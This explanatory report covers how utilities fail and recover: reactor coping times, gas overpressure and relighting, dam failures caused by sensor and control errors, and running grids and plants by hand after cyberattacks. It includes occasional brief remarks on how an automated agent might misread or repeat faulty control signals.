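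The reactors had also been shut down for at least four years, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026). By the approximation above, each would give off only about 0.2 MW, less than a hundredth of what it gave off an hour after shutdown. Staff could switch off the pumps only because the heat was so low. If the diesel had run out, they would probably have had many days before the water boiled down to the fuel. During the month-long outage, UN News (2025) reported that a complete blackout could eventually melt the fuel, but that the plant also had mobile diesel generators.

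The diesel supply was less secure. During the August outage, the IAEA warned that without outside power or more deliveries, the plant could face a station blackout in about ten days. The plant's operators said they had enough fuel but could not replenish it because of shelling on the access roads, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026). On 5 December, crews repaired the line during a local ceasefire, the ninth that the IAEA had arranged for such work.

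Zaporizhzhia's record is a poor guide to how a reactor that had just been running at full power would fare. Such a reactor could last for days with working diesel generators, but without them staff might have only hours to restore cooling.

### Coping times compared

The times below are typical, but a particular site may last much longer or fail much sooner. They assume no backup generator is running, except in the last row.

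| Plant or service | What it has stored | Coping time | What fails afterwards | Recovery once power returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factory | Almost nothing | Less than a second | Wafers in production, some tools | Weeks |
| Sewage pumping station | Empty space in its pit | An hour or two | Sewage overflows, pumps may flood | Hours, or weeks if motors need repair |
| Aluminium smelter | Heat | 2 to 6 hours | Cells freeze and linings crack | 6 to 12 months |
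| Recently running nuclear reactor | Battery charge and water | Hours to about 3 days | Fuel melts | Reactor permanently lost |
| City water supply | Water in tanks | 8 to 24 hours | Pressure drops and water may be contaminated | Days to weeks |
| Glass furnace | Heat | Many hours to a few days | Brick lining cracks | Months |
| Light house at −15 °C | Heat | About a day | Pipes burst | Days to weeks |
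| Concrete apartment block at −15 °C | Heat | 2 to 4 days, less for exposed pipes | Pipes and radiators burst | Weeks |
| Nuclear plant shut down for four years, on diesel | Diesel and water | Weeks | Fuel overheats | Years, if fuel melts |

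## Gas overpressure and the work of relighting

If pressure in a town's gas pipes rises too high, buildings can catch fire within minutes. If it drops too low, burners and pilot lights go out, and crews have to visit every customer before gas can safely flow again. A gas outage may therefore last for days even when every pipe is intact.

### How a gas network steps pressure down

Long-distance pipelines carry gas at several hundred pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure, because moving large volumes takes high pressure. Household appliances in the United States usually need no more than half a psi. On the way, the gas passes through regulators, valves that adjust themselves to hold a steady pressure downstream. A small tube called a sensing line connects each regulator to the pipe it controls. The valve opens further when the pressure in that pipe drops and closes when it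 rises.

In most newer networks, the street pipes carry gas at much more than household pressure, and a regulator at each building's meter reduces it. A failed regulator endangers one building. In older low-pressure networks, regulator stations that each serve many streets reduce the gas to the pressure appliances use. Nothing at the house limits the pressure, so a fault at one station can affect every customer.

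The flow of gas through a burner grows roughly with the square root of the pressure, so a rise from 0.5 to 2.5 psi multiplies the flow, and with it the heat of the flame, by about 2.2. The flame may then reach beyond the appliance and ignite whatever is nearby. High pressure can also blow the flame out, so that unburnt gas fills the building, or push gas through valves and seals made for 0.5 psi. In Centralia, Missouri, in 1982, gas at 47 psi entered a low-pressure network, where it made some flames too large, blew out others, and destroyed 12 buildings.

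### Merrimack Valley, September 2018

On 13 September 2018, a contractor's crew in Lawrence, Massachusetts, was replacing an old cast-iron gas main with a plastic one. Columbia Gas of Massachusetts owned the network and supplied it through 14 regulator stations that cut the pressure from about 75 psi to about 0.5 psi. At the Winthrop Avenue station, the pressure-sensing lines were still connected to the old main.

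Shortly before 16:00, the crew cut the old main off from the network. The pressure inside it fell, and the regulators half a mile away opened to bring it back up. This sent more gas into the new main but none into the old one, so the measured pressure kept falling. The regulators opened all the way, and high-pressure gas poured into the network.

The times below come from *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport and pipeline accidents.

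| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:57 | Pressure in the network begins to rise suddenly |
| 16:04 | First high-pressure alarm sounds in the company's control room in Ohio |
| 16:11 | Lawrence's fire department receives word of the fires |
| 16:30 | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears gas rushing through the regulators and shuts them |
| 17:19 | A gauge at a nearby house still shows 2.5 psi |
| 19:24 | Crews finish closing the valves that isolate the network |
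| 06:27 the next day | Staff confirm that all 14 stations are shut |

An 18-year-old man died when a house exploded and its chimney fell on the car he was sitting in. Another 22 people went to hospital. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings and destroyed at least five homes. Officials asked more than 50,000 people to leave and had the electricity cut off so that it could not ignite escaping gas. The gas shutdown affected 10,894 customers, including 2,447 outside the immediate area whose supply the company cut as a precaution. Most customers in the affected area had gas again by 16 December, three months after the explosions.

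Tests after the accident found nothing wrong with the regulators. They worked as designed, but they were responding to a pressure that was no longer the pressure in the network. False water-level readings can make a reservoir's controls respond wrongly in the same way.

The station had two regulators in series, with the second as a backup to hold the pressure down if the first failed. But both sensing lines ran to the same main, so one cut disabled both. BC Hydro's synchronism check had a similar weakness because it shared a faulty signal with the instruments it was supposed to check.

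Gauges elsewhere in the network showed the pressure rising while it fell in the old main. They sent their readings to the control room but not to the regulators, and the control room could not operate any valves. An agent there might have spotted the contradiction sooner than a person, but would still have had to telephone a technician. An agent that controlled the regulators using only their sensing lines would have detected only the falling pressure and opened them too.

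An almost identical mistake in El Paso, Texas, in 1977 had sent high-pressure gas into more than 750 customers' service lines. Columbia's parent company, NiSource, warned its staff in 2015 that isolating a sensing line could lead to a "catastrophic event". But its precautions applied only to digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, and the crew in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet away.

At least one manager had written in 2016 that the sensing lines would have to move, but the crew's instructions did not mention them. NiSource put part of the blame on the city of Lawrence, which had suspended the project for more than a year. Nearly all the staff changed in that time. The NTSB concluded that the delay made no difference. That is hard to prove, since some of the earlier staff knew about the lines and might have remembered them. Even without a delay, though, a safety step that depends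 on someone remembering it is weak protection.

### Why restoring gas takes so long

An electricity company can reconnect thousands of customers by closing one breaker. A gas company that has let its network lose pressure has to work through several steps:

1. Crews close the valve at every customer's meter. Otherwise, returning gas could escape through any appliance that was on when the supply failed. Many modern appliances shut off the gas when their flame goes out, but the company rarely knows which homes have older ones.
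2. They test the mains for leaks and repair any they find.
3. They purge the air that has entered the pipes by pushing it out with gas at controlled openings. A mixture of roughly 5 to 15% natural gas in air can explode.
4. They bring the mains back to normal pressure, with the customers' valves still closed.
5. They return to each home, check its pipes and appliances, open the valve and relight the pilots.

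The two rounds of visits usually take the most time. As with repairs after a hurricane, the length of a round depends on the number of crews. If 200 crews each visit 10 homes a day, a round of 10,000 homes takes 10,000 / (200 × 10) = 5 days. Two rounds take at least 10 days, plus the time for testing and purging between them.

Closing a valve outside a house is quicker than relighting the appliances inside. If crews could close 30 valves a day, the first round would take less than two days and the total time would fall to about a week. But many residents will be out when a crew calls, and each missed visit requires another trip.

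Gas companies can borrow crews, as Columbia did when 27 other companies sent it 586 technicians. Borrowing works less well for a larger outage. If all of Columbia's roughly 325,000 Massachusetts customers had lost gas, the same technicians, each visiting ten homes a day, would have needed 55 days for each round of visits.

### Outages without overpressure

On 21 January 2019, Newport, Rhode Island, lost its gas supply because the pressure fell too low. Newport is near the end of a pipeline branch, and the weather was among the coldest in a decade. The Rhode Island Division of Public Utilities and Carriers' *Summary Investigation Into the Aquidneck Island Gas Service Interruption* (2019) traces the drop to three causes. Customers along the branch were drawing more gas than they had booked. A plant in Providence that supplied extra gas from liquefied stocks shut down when its backup power system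 failed. The third cause was a programming error at a metering station in Weymouth, Massachusetts.

When the pipeline's operators ordered more gas through Weymouth, the controller there used a wrong conversion factor and greatly overestimated the flow. The valves kept opening and closing, and the flow dropped by almost three-quarters instead of rising by a quarter. The factor had probably been wrong since September. Simulations by Enbridge, the pipeline's owner, indicated that the outage would not have happened without all three causes. Enbridge had an interest in the result, and the state's investigators did not check the model independently.

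Gas travels through pipelines at only 10 to 30 miles per hour, and the gas already in the pipes acts as a small reserve, so Newport's supply failed over hours. Pressure at the only supply point for the town and its neighbours fell from 477 psi before dawn to 36 psi just after midday. By 18:30 the pressure had recovered to 257 psi, but the company had received 1,325 calls about weak or missing gas. At 18:50 the company decided to shut down Newport's whole low-pressure network, because many pilot lights were already out and returning gas could have escaped into homes.

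The shutdown and an earlier one in neighbouring Middletown cut off 7,455 customers, more than five times as many as had called. The company had no workable plan for isolating only the affected streets. The investigators thought portable equipment for supplying liquefied gas would probably have prevented the outage, but the company had left it in storage that winter. The first unit arrived at 20:30, too late to help.

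Crews began to repressurise the network on Friday, four days after the shutdown, according to Associated Press (2019). The outage lasted seven days, so they must have relit about 2,500 homes a day, or ten homes for each of 250 crews. The local company's parent, National Grid (2019), said a thousand employees took part. The outage cost the local company more than $25 million, or about $3,400 per customer, although the pipes were intact.

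In February 2011, severe cold reduced the supply of gas to the US Southwest. FERC's *Outages and Curtailments* reports that more than 50,000 customers lost gas, including 30,000 in New Mexico, 20,000 in Arizona and nearly 900 in El Paso. Power cuts in the region affected 4.4 million electricity customers between 2 and 4 February. The *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the 2011 Southwest Cold Weather Event* says the gas outages affected far fewer customers but lasted longer because of the relighting. If each crew visited ten homes a day, 200 crews would need 15 days for each round of visits to 30,000 customers, and 1,000 crews would need three.

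| Outage | Pressure fault | Customers without gas | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellston, Ohio, 2012 | Too high | More than 300 | 14 hours |
| Newport area, 2019 | Too low | 7,455 | 7 days |
| US Southwest, 2011 | Too low | More than 50,000 | Longer than the power cuts |
| Merrimack Valley, 2018 | Too high | 10,894 | 3 months for most |

The Merrimack Valley outage affected about one and a half times as many customers as Newport's but lasted roughly 13 times as long. Relighting accounts for little of the difference. Buildings had burned, and any appliance exposed to the high pressure might have been unsafe. Columbia also replaced the old low-pressure network with a high-pressure one before restoring service. Some of the three months was therefore spent upgrading the network rather than repairing it, though the century-old iron pipes would have been slow to test and hard to trust.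 Overpressure does not always cause much damage. In Wellston, an operator's error during an inspection caused an outage small enough for crews to resolve within a day.

### What changed afterwards

Homes in the rebuilt part of the Merrimack Valley now have their own regulators. NiSource mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs and began fitting automatic pressure controls and remote monitors to all its low-pressure networks. Within four months, Massachusetts passed a law requiring a licensed engineer to approve gas work that could endanger the public.

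National rules have taken much longer. In 2019, the NTSB recommended that low-pressure networks have protection that no single error or equipment failure can defeat. Congress ordered new rules in 2020, and the federal pipeline regulator proposed them in 2023. An advisory committee endorsed the main proposals in May 2026. A gas-association official estimates that the final version will appear in the second quarter of 2027, according to ITS (2026), a training company for the pipeline industry.

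Under the proposal, any low-pressure station that a company builds, replaces or relocates would need remote monitoring and at least two methods of overpressure protection. Companies would have to keep records of where their sensing lines run, and a qualified person would have to watch the pressure during risky construction work. Existing stations would probably get more time to comply. According to *The Distribution Rule Advances* (Speicher, 2026), the regulatory agency is also considering letting companies use the same method twice. Two identical devices can be enough if each measures the pressure separately. The regulators at Winthrop Avenue did not measure it separately, and a third with its sensing line on the old main would have opened too.

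Companies can choose between several kinds of independent protection. A relief valve opens when the pressure in the pipe gets too high, which keeps customers supplied but vents flammable gas into the street. A slam-shut valve closes and stays closed until someone resets it. It prevents fires as long as it senses the pressure in the live main, but if no other station can take over the supply, every flame downstream goes out. A false alarm at a slam-shut valve that serves 10,000 homes could leave them without heating for a week or more, while a false alarm at a breaker may cut off a district's electricity for a few minutes.

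## Dam and hydropower failures from control and sensor errors

Opening the breaker on a hydroelectric generator removes its electrical load but not the water that drives it. The turbine speeds up until its gates cut off the flow, and the pipe behind it may hold thousands of tonnes of moving water. If a gate stops water travelling at speed v almost at once, the pressure behind the gate jumps by as much as an extra depth of water

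ΔH = c v / g,

where c is the speed of pressure waves in the pipe, about 1,000 metres per second, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 6 metres per second, that is more than 600 metres of water, enough to burst most pipes. Engineers call this water hammer. To avoid it, the gates must close gradually, even though the turbine is running too fast in the meantime.

The reservoir is a hazard too. If a volume V of water, with density ρ, lies at a height h above the turbines, its energy is

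E = ρ g V h.

The upper reservoir of the Taum Sauk plant in Missouri held about 5.4 million cubic metres of water roughly 250 metres above the turbines, storing about 3.7 GWh of energy. At its full output of 450 MW, the plant would have taken about eight hours to use that energy. In December 2005 the reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes, releasing energy at an average rate of nearly 9 GW.

### Taum Sauk, December 2005

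Taum Sauk is a pumped-storage plant, which pumps water up to a mountain reservoir when electricity is cheap and lets it flow back down through turbines when demand is high. No river runs into the upper reservoir, so its designers gave it no spillway (a channel that carries surplus water safely past a dam). A ring of dumped rock, faced with concrete and topped by a ten-foot concrete wall, held the water. Other dams of this type had such walls only to stop waves, but Taum Sauk's owner, AmerenUE, routinely stored water six to eight feet up the wall.

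Hendron, Ehasz and Paul investigated the Taum Sauk failure for FERC, which regulates US hydropower dams. *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (2006) traces the failure to water-level sensors that AmerenUE had installed in 2004 along with a waterproof liner. The sensors sat inside plastic pipes on the reservoir's inner slope and measured the pressure of the water above them. Bolting the pipes to the concrete would have pierced the liner, so steel cables fixed only at the top and bottom held them in place. The flow from the pumps pushed the pipes sideways, which pulled the sensors upward. Each foot they rose lowered the reading by a foot.

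AmerenUE had several warnings. On 25 September 2005, water went over the wall. Two days later, staff found the water within four inches of the top, although the instruments showed a normal level. They stopped using one sensor that disagreed with the other two and added 0.4 feet to the reading. After seeing in early October that the pipes had moved, they lowered the pumps' shutoff level by two feet, but the pipes were still loose in December.

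Two backup probes were supposed to stop the pumps if water touched them. They were mounted at one point on the ring-shaped wall, just below its top, but the rock had settled unevenly since 1963, and 33 sections of the wall were lower than the upper probe. According to a staff email, the probes were set high so that waves would not cause false shutdowns. Both probes also had to stay wet for a minute before they would stop a pump.

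| Water level on 14 December 2005 | Feet above sea level |
|---|---|
| Reading when the last pump stopped | 1,593.7 |
| Automatic shutdown of the last pump | 1,594.0 |
| Lowest point of the wall | 1,597.0 |
| Backup probes | About 1,597.4 and 1,597.7 |
| Probable true peak | Up to 1,597.7 |

At 05:15 an operator at another dam remotely stopped the last pump, just before it would have stopped automatically. By then water had probably been spilling over the lowest part of the wall for about eight minutes.

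The overflow was only a few inches deep where the dam failed, but it fell ten feet and hit the rock at about 25 feet per second. Up to 45% of the rockfill was sand or finer material, which washed away easily. The investigators think this erosion undermined the wall until a section slid or toppled. Losing a single 60-foot-wide section would have released about 200 cubic metres of water per second onto the slope. The final breach was 720 feet wide at the top.

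More than a billion gallons of water rushed down the mountain. It destroyed a house in a state park and injured the family of five who lived there, according to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2006). Nobody died, but the water also crossed a campground that would probably have been much busier in summer.

Replacing the reservoir cost $491 million, according to the Missouri Public Service Commission's *Staff's Construction Audit and Prudence Review of Taum Sauk Project* (2011). AmerenUE also settled with the state for about $225 million and with FERC for $15 million, bringing the total to roughly $730 million. The plant returned to service in April 2010, four years and four months after the breach. AmerenUE spent 20 of those months waiting for permission to rebuild.

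An existing pressure gauge in the plant's main water pipe could have revealed the error, because it gave a good estimate of the reservoir's level whenever the pumps and turbines were idle. On the morning before the failure, it showed the water 4.2 feet higher than the sensors did. That night, the sensors showed no rise for 12 minutes while both pumps were running, although the pumps should have raised the level by about two feet.

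Commercial pressure also reduced the safety margin. The Southeast Missourian reported that AmerenUE filled the reservoir as high as possible because every foot of water meant more electricity to sell. The plant's superintendent told police that after he lowered the level slightly in October, he felt pressure from his bosses. Nobody was on site at night to monitor the water level.

Hendron and colleagues concluded that a spillway large enough for the flow from both pumps would have prevented the failure. A stronger dam might also have survived. Pumps once overfilled the upper reservoir at Cabin Creek in Colorado, which also had no spillway. The dam there held, and it was made of cleaner, compacted rock with a gentler slope.

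The new reservoir at Taum Sauk has concrete walls and a spillway. Witt's *Taum Sauk Pumped Storage Energy Center* lists pressure sensors, radar, conductivity probes, a mechanical float switch and a camera for checking the water level. These work in different ways, so a loose pipe could not make them all give false readings.

### Sayano-Shushenskaya, August 2009

The Sayano-Shushenskaya plant in Siberia, Russia's largest hydroelectric station, had ten generating units of 640 MW each. In each unit, water spun a turbine beneath a heavy steel cover held down by a ring of bolts.

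On 16 August 2009, a fire disrupted communications at the Bratsk hydroelectric plant, which usually made most of the adjustments needed to match the region's generation to demand. Grid dispatchers transferred this role to Sayano-Shushenskaya. That plant's output varied between 2,800 and 4,400 MW overnight, according to Water Power Magazine, and unit 2 had the largest swings.

Turbines of this kind run smoothly near full output. In a range below that, the water leaving the turbine swirls and causes pressure pulses that shake the machine. Operators try to pass through this range quickly and as seldom as possible. Unit 2 went through it six times before the accident. It was already vibrating badly, and repairs earlier in the year had not fixed the fault. By the morning of 17 August, the vibration at one bearing had reached 840 microns (thousandths of a millimetre), against a limit of 160, according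 to the Investigative Committee of Russia. A new vibration monitor on the unit was out of service.

At 08:13 the cover tore loose, and water threw the turbine and generator upward. Russia's industrial safety chief said part of the unit flew 14 metres into the air (Gutterman, 2009, *Negligence a Factor in Russian Power Plant Accident That Killed 75*), while a witness estimated about three metres. One unit took in almost 360 tonnes of water per second at its rated flow, and this water now poured into the turbine hall. The flood short-circuited equipment and cut off the plant's own power. Staff had to close the intake gates at the top of the dam by hand, which took more than an hour.

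The 2009 Sayano-Shushenskaya accident killed 75 people, destroyed or severely damaged nine of the plant's ten units, and took all 6,400 MW out of service. *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update* (Hamill, 2020) reports that the four least damaged units ran again temporarily in 2010, the first new unit started in December 2011, and all ten had been replaced by the end of 2014. Work on new control and safety equipment continued until 2017.

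### What caused the cover to fail

Rostekhnadzor, the Russian safety regulator, concluded in October 2009 that vibration had fatigued the bolts until they broke. According to a Japanese summary of the findings, investigators examined 49 bolts and found no sign of fracture on six, which suggested that their nuts had been missing. Power Magazine's *Russian Report Finds Hydroelectric Plant Catastrophe Resulted from Negligence, Laxity* reported that the regulator also blamed faults in design, operation and repair, and named six senior officials. A court later convicted seven managers and employees of the plant.

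Hamill, a retired hydropower engineer, argues that broken bolts do not explain the force that lifted the unit, or why units 7 and 9 failed moments later. He thinks the gates closed too quickly when the generators lost their load. Water already below the turbine would have kept moving and left a partial vacuum behind it, then rushed back and struck the cover from underneath. The head of Rostekhnadzor rejected the hydraulic shock theory eight days after the accident, according to Interfax's *Watchdog says broken turbine blade, generator gyration not causes of Sayano-Shushenskaya HPP* (2009). Representatives of RusHydro, the plant's owner, also rejected it in 2015.

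Once the bolts had failed, ordinary water pressure might have been enough to lift unit 2. Its moving parts, cover and bearing together weighed roughly 1,600 tonnes. Spread over a circle seven metres across, that weight equals the pressure of about 42 metres of water. The plant's turbines operated under 194 metres, so only part of the available pressure had to reach the underside of the cover to lift the unit.

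This does not account for units 7 and 9. If the flood cut off their load and controls while their gates were open, they may have spun until they broke, but that is also unproven. Hamill's theory depends on how fast the gates closed, and he found no published figure for that speed. Other engineers have proposed different causes. V. V. Tetelmin, a researcher at a Russian hydraulic engineering institute, suggests that the dam's movement made the vibration worse.

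Control decisions matter in both main explanations. In the official account, the dispatchers kept changing the output of a machine that was already failing. Their requests for more or less power were routine, and an agent balancing the grid would have made similar ones unless it also had vibration readings and an instruction to obey the limit. If Hamill is right, a badly chosen gate speed could destroy a turbine even if its bolts were sound.

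### Cleveland Dam, October 2020

A release of water can kill people without damaging the dam. Cleveland Dam, on the Capilano River near Vancouver, has a large spillway gate that lowers to let water out. On 1 October 2020, the gate opened unexpectedly during maintenance. The flow increased from a trickle to more than 400 cubic metres per second, and the river rose more than three metres at one popular fishing spot, according to North Shore News.

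People were fishing, walking and picnicking downstream. The water reached them within minutes, and no alarm sounded. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials says the water swept away at least five people. A father and son died, and searchers never found the son's body.

The dam's operator, Metro Vancouver, identified human error in programming the gate's control system as the clearest contributing factor, and later dismissed three employees. But the same computerised system had already caused several uncontrolled releases in the early 2000s, according to CTV News' *'Human error,' computer system responsible for fatal spill from B.C. dam*. The case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)* reports that Metro Vancouver had also considered a warning system before the accident but decided against it because of technical difficulties.

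After the deaths, the operator locked the gate for several days, then assigned extra staff to watch it when it had to reopen for heavy rain. The operator also began to consider a better public warning system, Global News reported. Extra staff could notice the gate moving unexpectedly, but people downstream would still need a warning before the water reached them.

### The Norwegian dam, April 2025

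In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at the Risevatnet dam in western Norway. It released 500 litres per second for four hours, according to ArcticToday. Norway's security police later blamed Russian hackers. Nobody was hurt, and the river could carry the extra water, as ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025) explains. The dam mainly serves a fish farm and is not connected to the power grid, so the incident did not affect the electricity supply.

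The Norwegian release totalled about 7,200 cubic metres. At 400 cubic metres per second, Cleveland Dam would release that much in 18 seconds. In four hours it would release 5.8 million cubic metres, slightly more than Taum Sauk's entire reservoir. The valve's small size limited the harm in Norway, even though the owner was slow to notice the change.

### Comparing the failures

| Dam | What operators assumed | What was true | Missing barrier | Recovery |
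|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taum Sauk | The water was more than three feet below the wall's lowest point | It was flowing over the wall | A spillway or correctly placed backup probes | Rebuilt in just over four years |
| Sayano-Shushenskaya | Unit 2 could safely follow demand | Its cover was close to failing | Automatic shutdown at high vibration | Ten new units in just over five years, but 75 people died |
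| Cleveland Dam | The gate would stay closed during maintenance | The control program could open it | A separate lock on the gate and a warning downstream | Dam intact, but two people died |
| Risevatnet | The valve was in its normal position | It was open | An alarm for unexpected flow | Complete once the valve closed |

The false reading at Taum Sauk resembles the one in the Merrimack Valley, where pressure regulators fed more gas into pipes that already held too much. Software could have caught the Taum Sauk error by comparing the amount of water pumped with the rise in the reservoir's level, and an agent could repeat this check every minute. The same agent might still overfill a reservoir if its goal were to store as much energy as possible and it treated the top of the wall as the limit.

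An ungated spillway works even if every sensor and program is wrong, but it would not have helped at Cleveland Dam, where the spillway gate caused the flood. A mechanical lock that staff had to release on site could have kept a programming error from moving the gate. However, such a lock could slow staff down during a storm, when they may need to open the gate quickly to protect the dam.

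## Losing the control system and running by hand

After the deaths at Cleveland Dam, the operator had extra staff watch the spillway gate because it could not rely on the computer that controlled the gate. When a company loses its whole control system, its breakers, pumps and turbines still work, but staff in the control room can no longer monitor or operate them. The company then needs people at many sites at once.

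At each site, a small, rugged computer called a controller reads the sensors and carries out commands. A radio, cable or mobile-phone link connects it to the servers and operators' screens in the control room. Protective relays usually need only their own measurements and a battery, so a site that has lost contact with the control room can still disconnect itself during a short circuit. The effect on customers depends on which part of the control system fails.

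| What fails | What usually happens at the site | What ends the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Screens and servers in the control room | Equipment keeps running on its last instructions | Reloading one set of computers |
| Communications link | The same | Repairing the link, often site by site |
| Controller that handles remote commands | The same | A visit to reload or replace it |
| Controller that runs the machine itself | The machine stops | Reloading its program, then restarting |

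### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers disabled controllers at the substations that connect at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms to the grid. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, says that local grid companies lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely. The farms kept generating power because the disabled controllers handled remote supervision, not the turbines and solar panels.

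CERT Polska judged that the attackers could have interrupted generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Losing control of such farms could matter more on a weaker grid. During Spain's restart eight months earlier, wind and solar output that operators could not control destabilised some of the electrical islands. In two cases the attackers in Poland also disabled protective relays, so a short circuit could have destroyed equipment.

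A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. He may have meant a large heat and power plant that supplies nearly that many customers. Attackers tried to erase its computers, but security software stopped them.

A smaller heat and power plant did briefly lose the use of its steam turbine and water treatment that morning. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) reports that both stopped at about 07:00. About half an hour later, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. The plant supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

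Maintenance was under way at the time, so the company first blamed a contractor's engineers. Investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened, and resetting the controllers had erased records that might have helped them. The attackers stayed active in the plant's network until about 10:10, well after the repairs had begun. Staff could likewise mistake an agent's error for a contractor's, and if they reloaded the controllers while the agent was still connected, it might repeat the command.

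### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers opened breakers at dozens of substations in Ukraine, cutting power to about 225,000 customers of three distribution companies. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) reports more than 50 substations. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by E-ISAC, the US electricity industry's information-sharing centre, and the training company SANS, reports at least 27 but describes that figure as too low.

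Operators took the control systems offline and sent engineers to the substations to operate the breakers by hand. Power was back within six hours. Even if every customer had waited the full six hours, the outage would have totaled 1.35 million customer-hours, less than twice the total for the longer of the two storms compared earlier.

The control systems took much longer to recover. The attack had permanently disabled the devices that carried commands from the control rooms to the substations, and it had also erased computers. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the companies still could not operate the breakers remotely more than two months later. The loss of remote control therefore lasted at least 240 times as long as the outage. Some of the delay was due to distrust. E&E News (2016) reported that the hardest-hit companies worked manually for months because they did not trust their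 networks enough to return to normal.

The companies were lucky with the weather. Temperatures in parts of Ukraine rose above 10 °C that day, although late December is usually below freezing. A winter storm in the next two months could have tripped many breakers that the control rooms could not have closed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024) says that some observers attribute the grid's resilience to cyberattacks partly to operators' skill with manual controls. It also notes that after the 2016 attack near Kyiv, staff closed breakers without a full view of the system, which put equipment at risk. Someone at a breaker may not know whether the line beyond it has a short circuit or whether the line's protective relays are working. Before closing the breaker, they need to check the relays and speak to someone who knows the state of the neighbouring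 substations.

### Norsk Hydro and Colonial Pipeline

On 19 March 2019, ransomware hit the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro, affecting its whole global organisation. Hydro says that four of its five business areas kept production close to normal, though with labour-intensive manual procedures. These included the smelters, which would have been in danger within hours if they had lost power.

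The fifth area, Extruded Solutions, presses aluminium into shapes for products such as window frames. Hydro told investors that the area was running at about half its capacity two days after the attack. One of its units, Building Systems, did not restart until a week after the attack, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*. *Update on cyber attack March 28* reported that, two days after restarting, Building Systems had reached 40 to 50% of normal output and the other units 80 to 85%. By early April, Building Systems was at about 75% and the others were at about 90%, but Hydro still relied on many workarounds.

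The type of work probably explains much of the difference. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, and its staff can measure temperatures and adjust cells without knowing who will buy the metal. An extrusion plant makes many different shapes to order. If the orders are on a locked computer, its staff may be able to run the press by hand but not know what to make.

Colonial Pipeline found ransomware in its business computers on 7 May 2021. As a precaution, the company shut down its 8,850 km pipeline, the largest for refined fuel in the United States. The shutdown caused a week of fuel shortages on the US East Coast, according to *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. The pipe was intact, and no public evidence shows that the ransomware reached the computers that controlled it. Colonial ran one section by hand for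 a limited time and began restarting the whole pipeline on 12 May.

The federal pipeline regulator inspected Colonial's control-room procedures in 2020 and told the company about the problems it found before the attack. It later proposed penalties of $986,400 for several probable violations, including a failure to prepare adequately for shutting down and restarting the pipeline by hand, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company*. A better manual plan still might not have kept the fuel moving, because the company did not yet know how far the attackers had got.

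Running by hand was also harder for Colonial than for Hydro's smelters. A smelter has workers on site day and night, all in one place, whereas a long pipeline's pumping stations are far apart. Staff at each station must coordinate with the others, because closing a valve too quickly at one can send a pressure surge down the line.

### What running by hand requires

To run equipment by hand, someone has to reach the site, and the equipment needs a switch, handwheel or lever that works without the failed computers. A touchscreen beside a pump is no help if it depends on a failed controller. Crews also need paper diagrams, switching instructions and telephone numbers, because a company that has lost its network may have lost its electronic copies too. Crews need radios or another way to talk to the control room, and they need practice, because a worker who has only watched a breaker close on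 a screen may not know how to check that it is safe to close.

People can only take over tasks that leave them enough time. The times below are typical or come from failures described earlier.

| Task | Time available | Can people do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a short circuit | About a tenth of a second | No, it needs a relay |
| Shed load after a sudden loss of generation | A few seconds | No, it needs automatic relays |
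| Stop a voltage rise like Spain's in April 2025 | About a minute | Only if someone is already at the controls |
| Raise the supply to a gas network that is losing pressure | Hours | Yes, if they can reach the valves and have gas to add |
| Refill a city's water tanks | 8 to 24 hours | Yes, if the pumps have local controls |
| Switch districts on and off in rolling blackouts | Hours between switches | Yes, with enough crews |

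A grid can therefore run for a while without its control room, but not without its relays. If an error disabled both, staff would be unable to protect the equipment they switched back on.

### Visiting 300 sites

Suppose a company has to reload or replace controllers at 300 sites. If it has ten crews and each completes one site a day, the work takes

300 / (10 × 1) = 30 days.

Restoring service can be much faster, because closing a breaker takes less time than installing a computer. Ten crews that each switched six sites a day would restore all 300 in five days. The Ukrainian companies were faster, reclosing 50 substations in six hours, which would take only nine crews if each handled one an hour.

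The 30-day estimate also holds only if every site's controller can be reloaded or a replacement is ready. If all 300 need replacing and the company has 50 spares and receives five more a week, the crews will use up the spares in five days, and the other 250 sites will wait up to 50 weeks. Adding ten crews would barely shorten the wait. E-ISAC advises companies to consider how many spare devices they would need to regain communication and control.

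Keeping sites staffed is harder than visiting them. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes 168 / 40 = 4.2 full-time workers, before allowing for holidays or illness. Staffing all 300 sites would take 1,260 people. Ten crews of two could cover only four sites, so the company would have to choose those where a delay would do the most harm and leave the rest to their relays and local controls.

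### Is the ability to run by hand shrinking?

There is good evidence that many sites now depend on remote control. CERT Polska describes substations like those at the Polish wind and solar farms as typically unmanned. A 500 MW coal-fired unit, for example, has workers on every shift, but a crew would have to drive to each of the ten 50 MW solar farms that might replace it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that operators may at first struggle to isolate their vital systems completely, partly because of staffing levels.

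Practice may also be too easy. The Congressional Research Service found that exercises and grid models often start with everything working, including communications. Staff who train this way learn to handle a sudden emergency on an intact grid, but they don't learn to run a damaged one for weeks.

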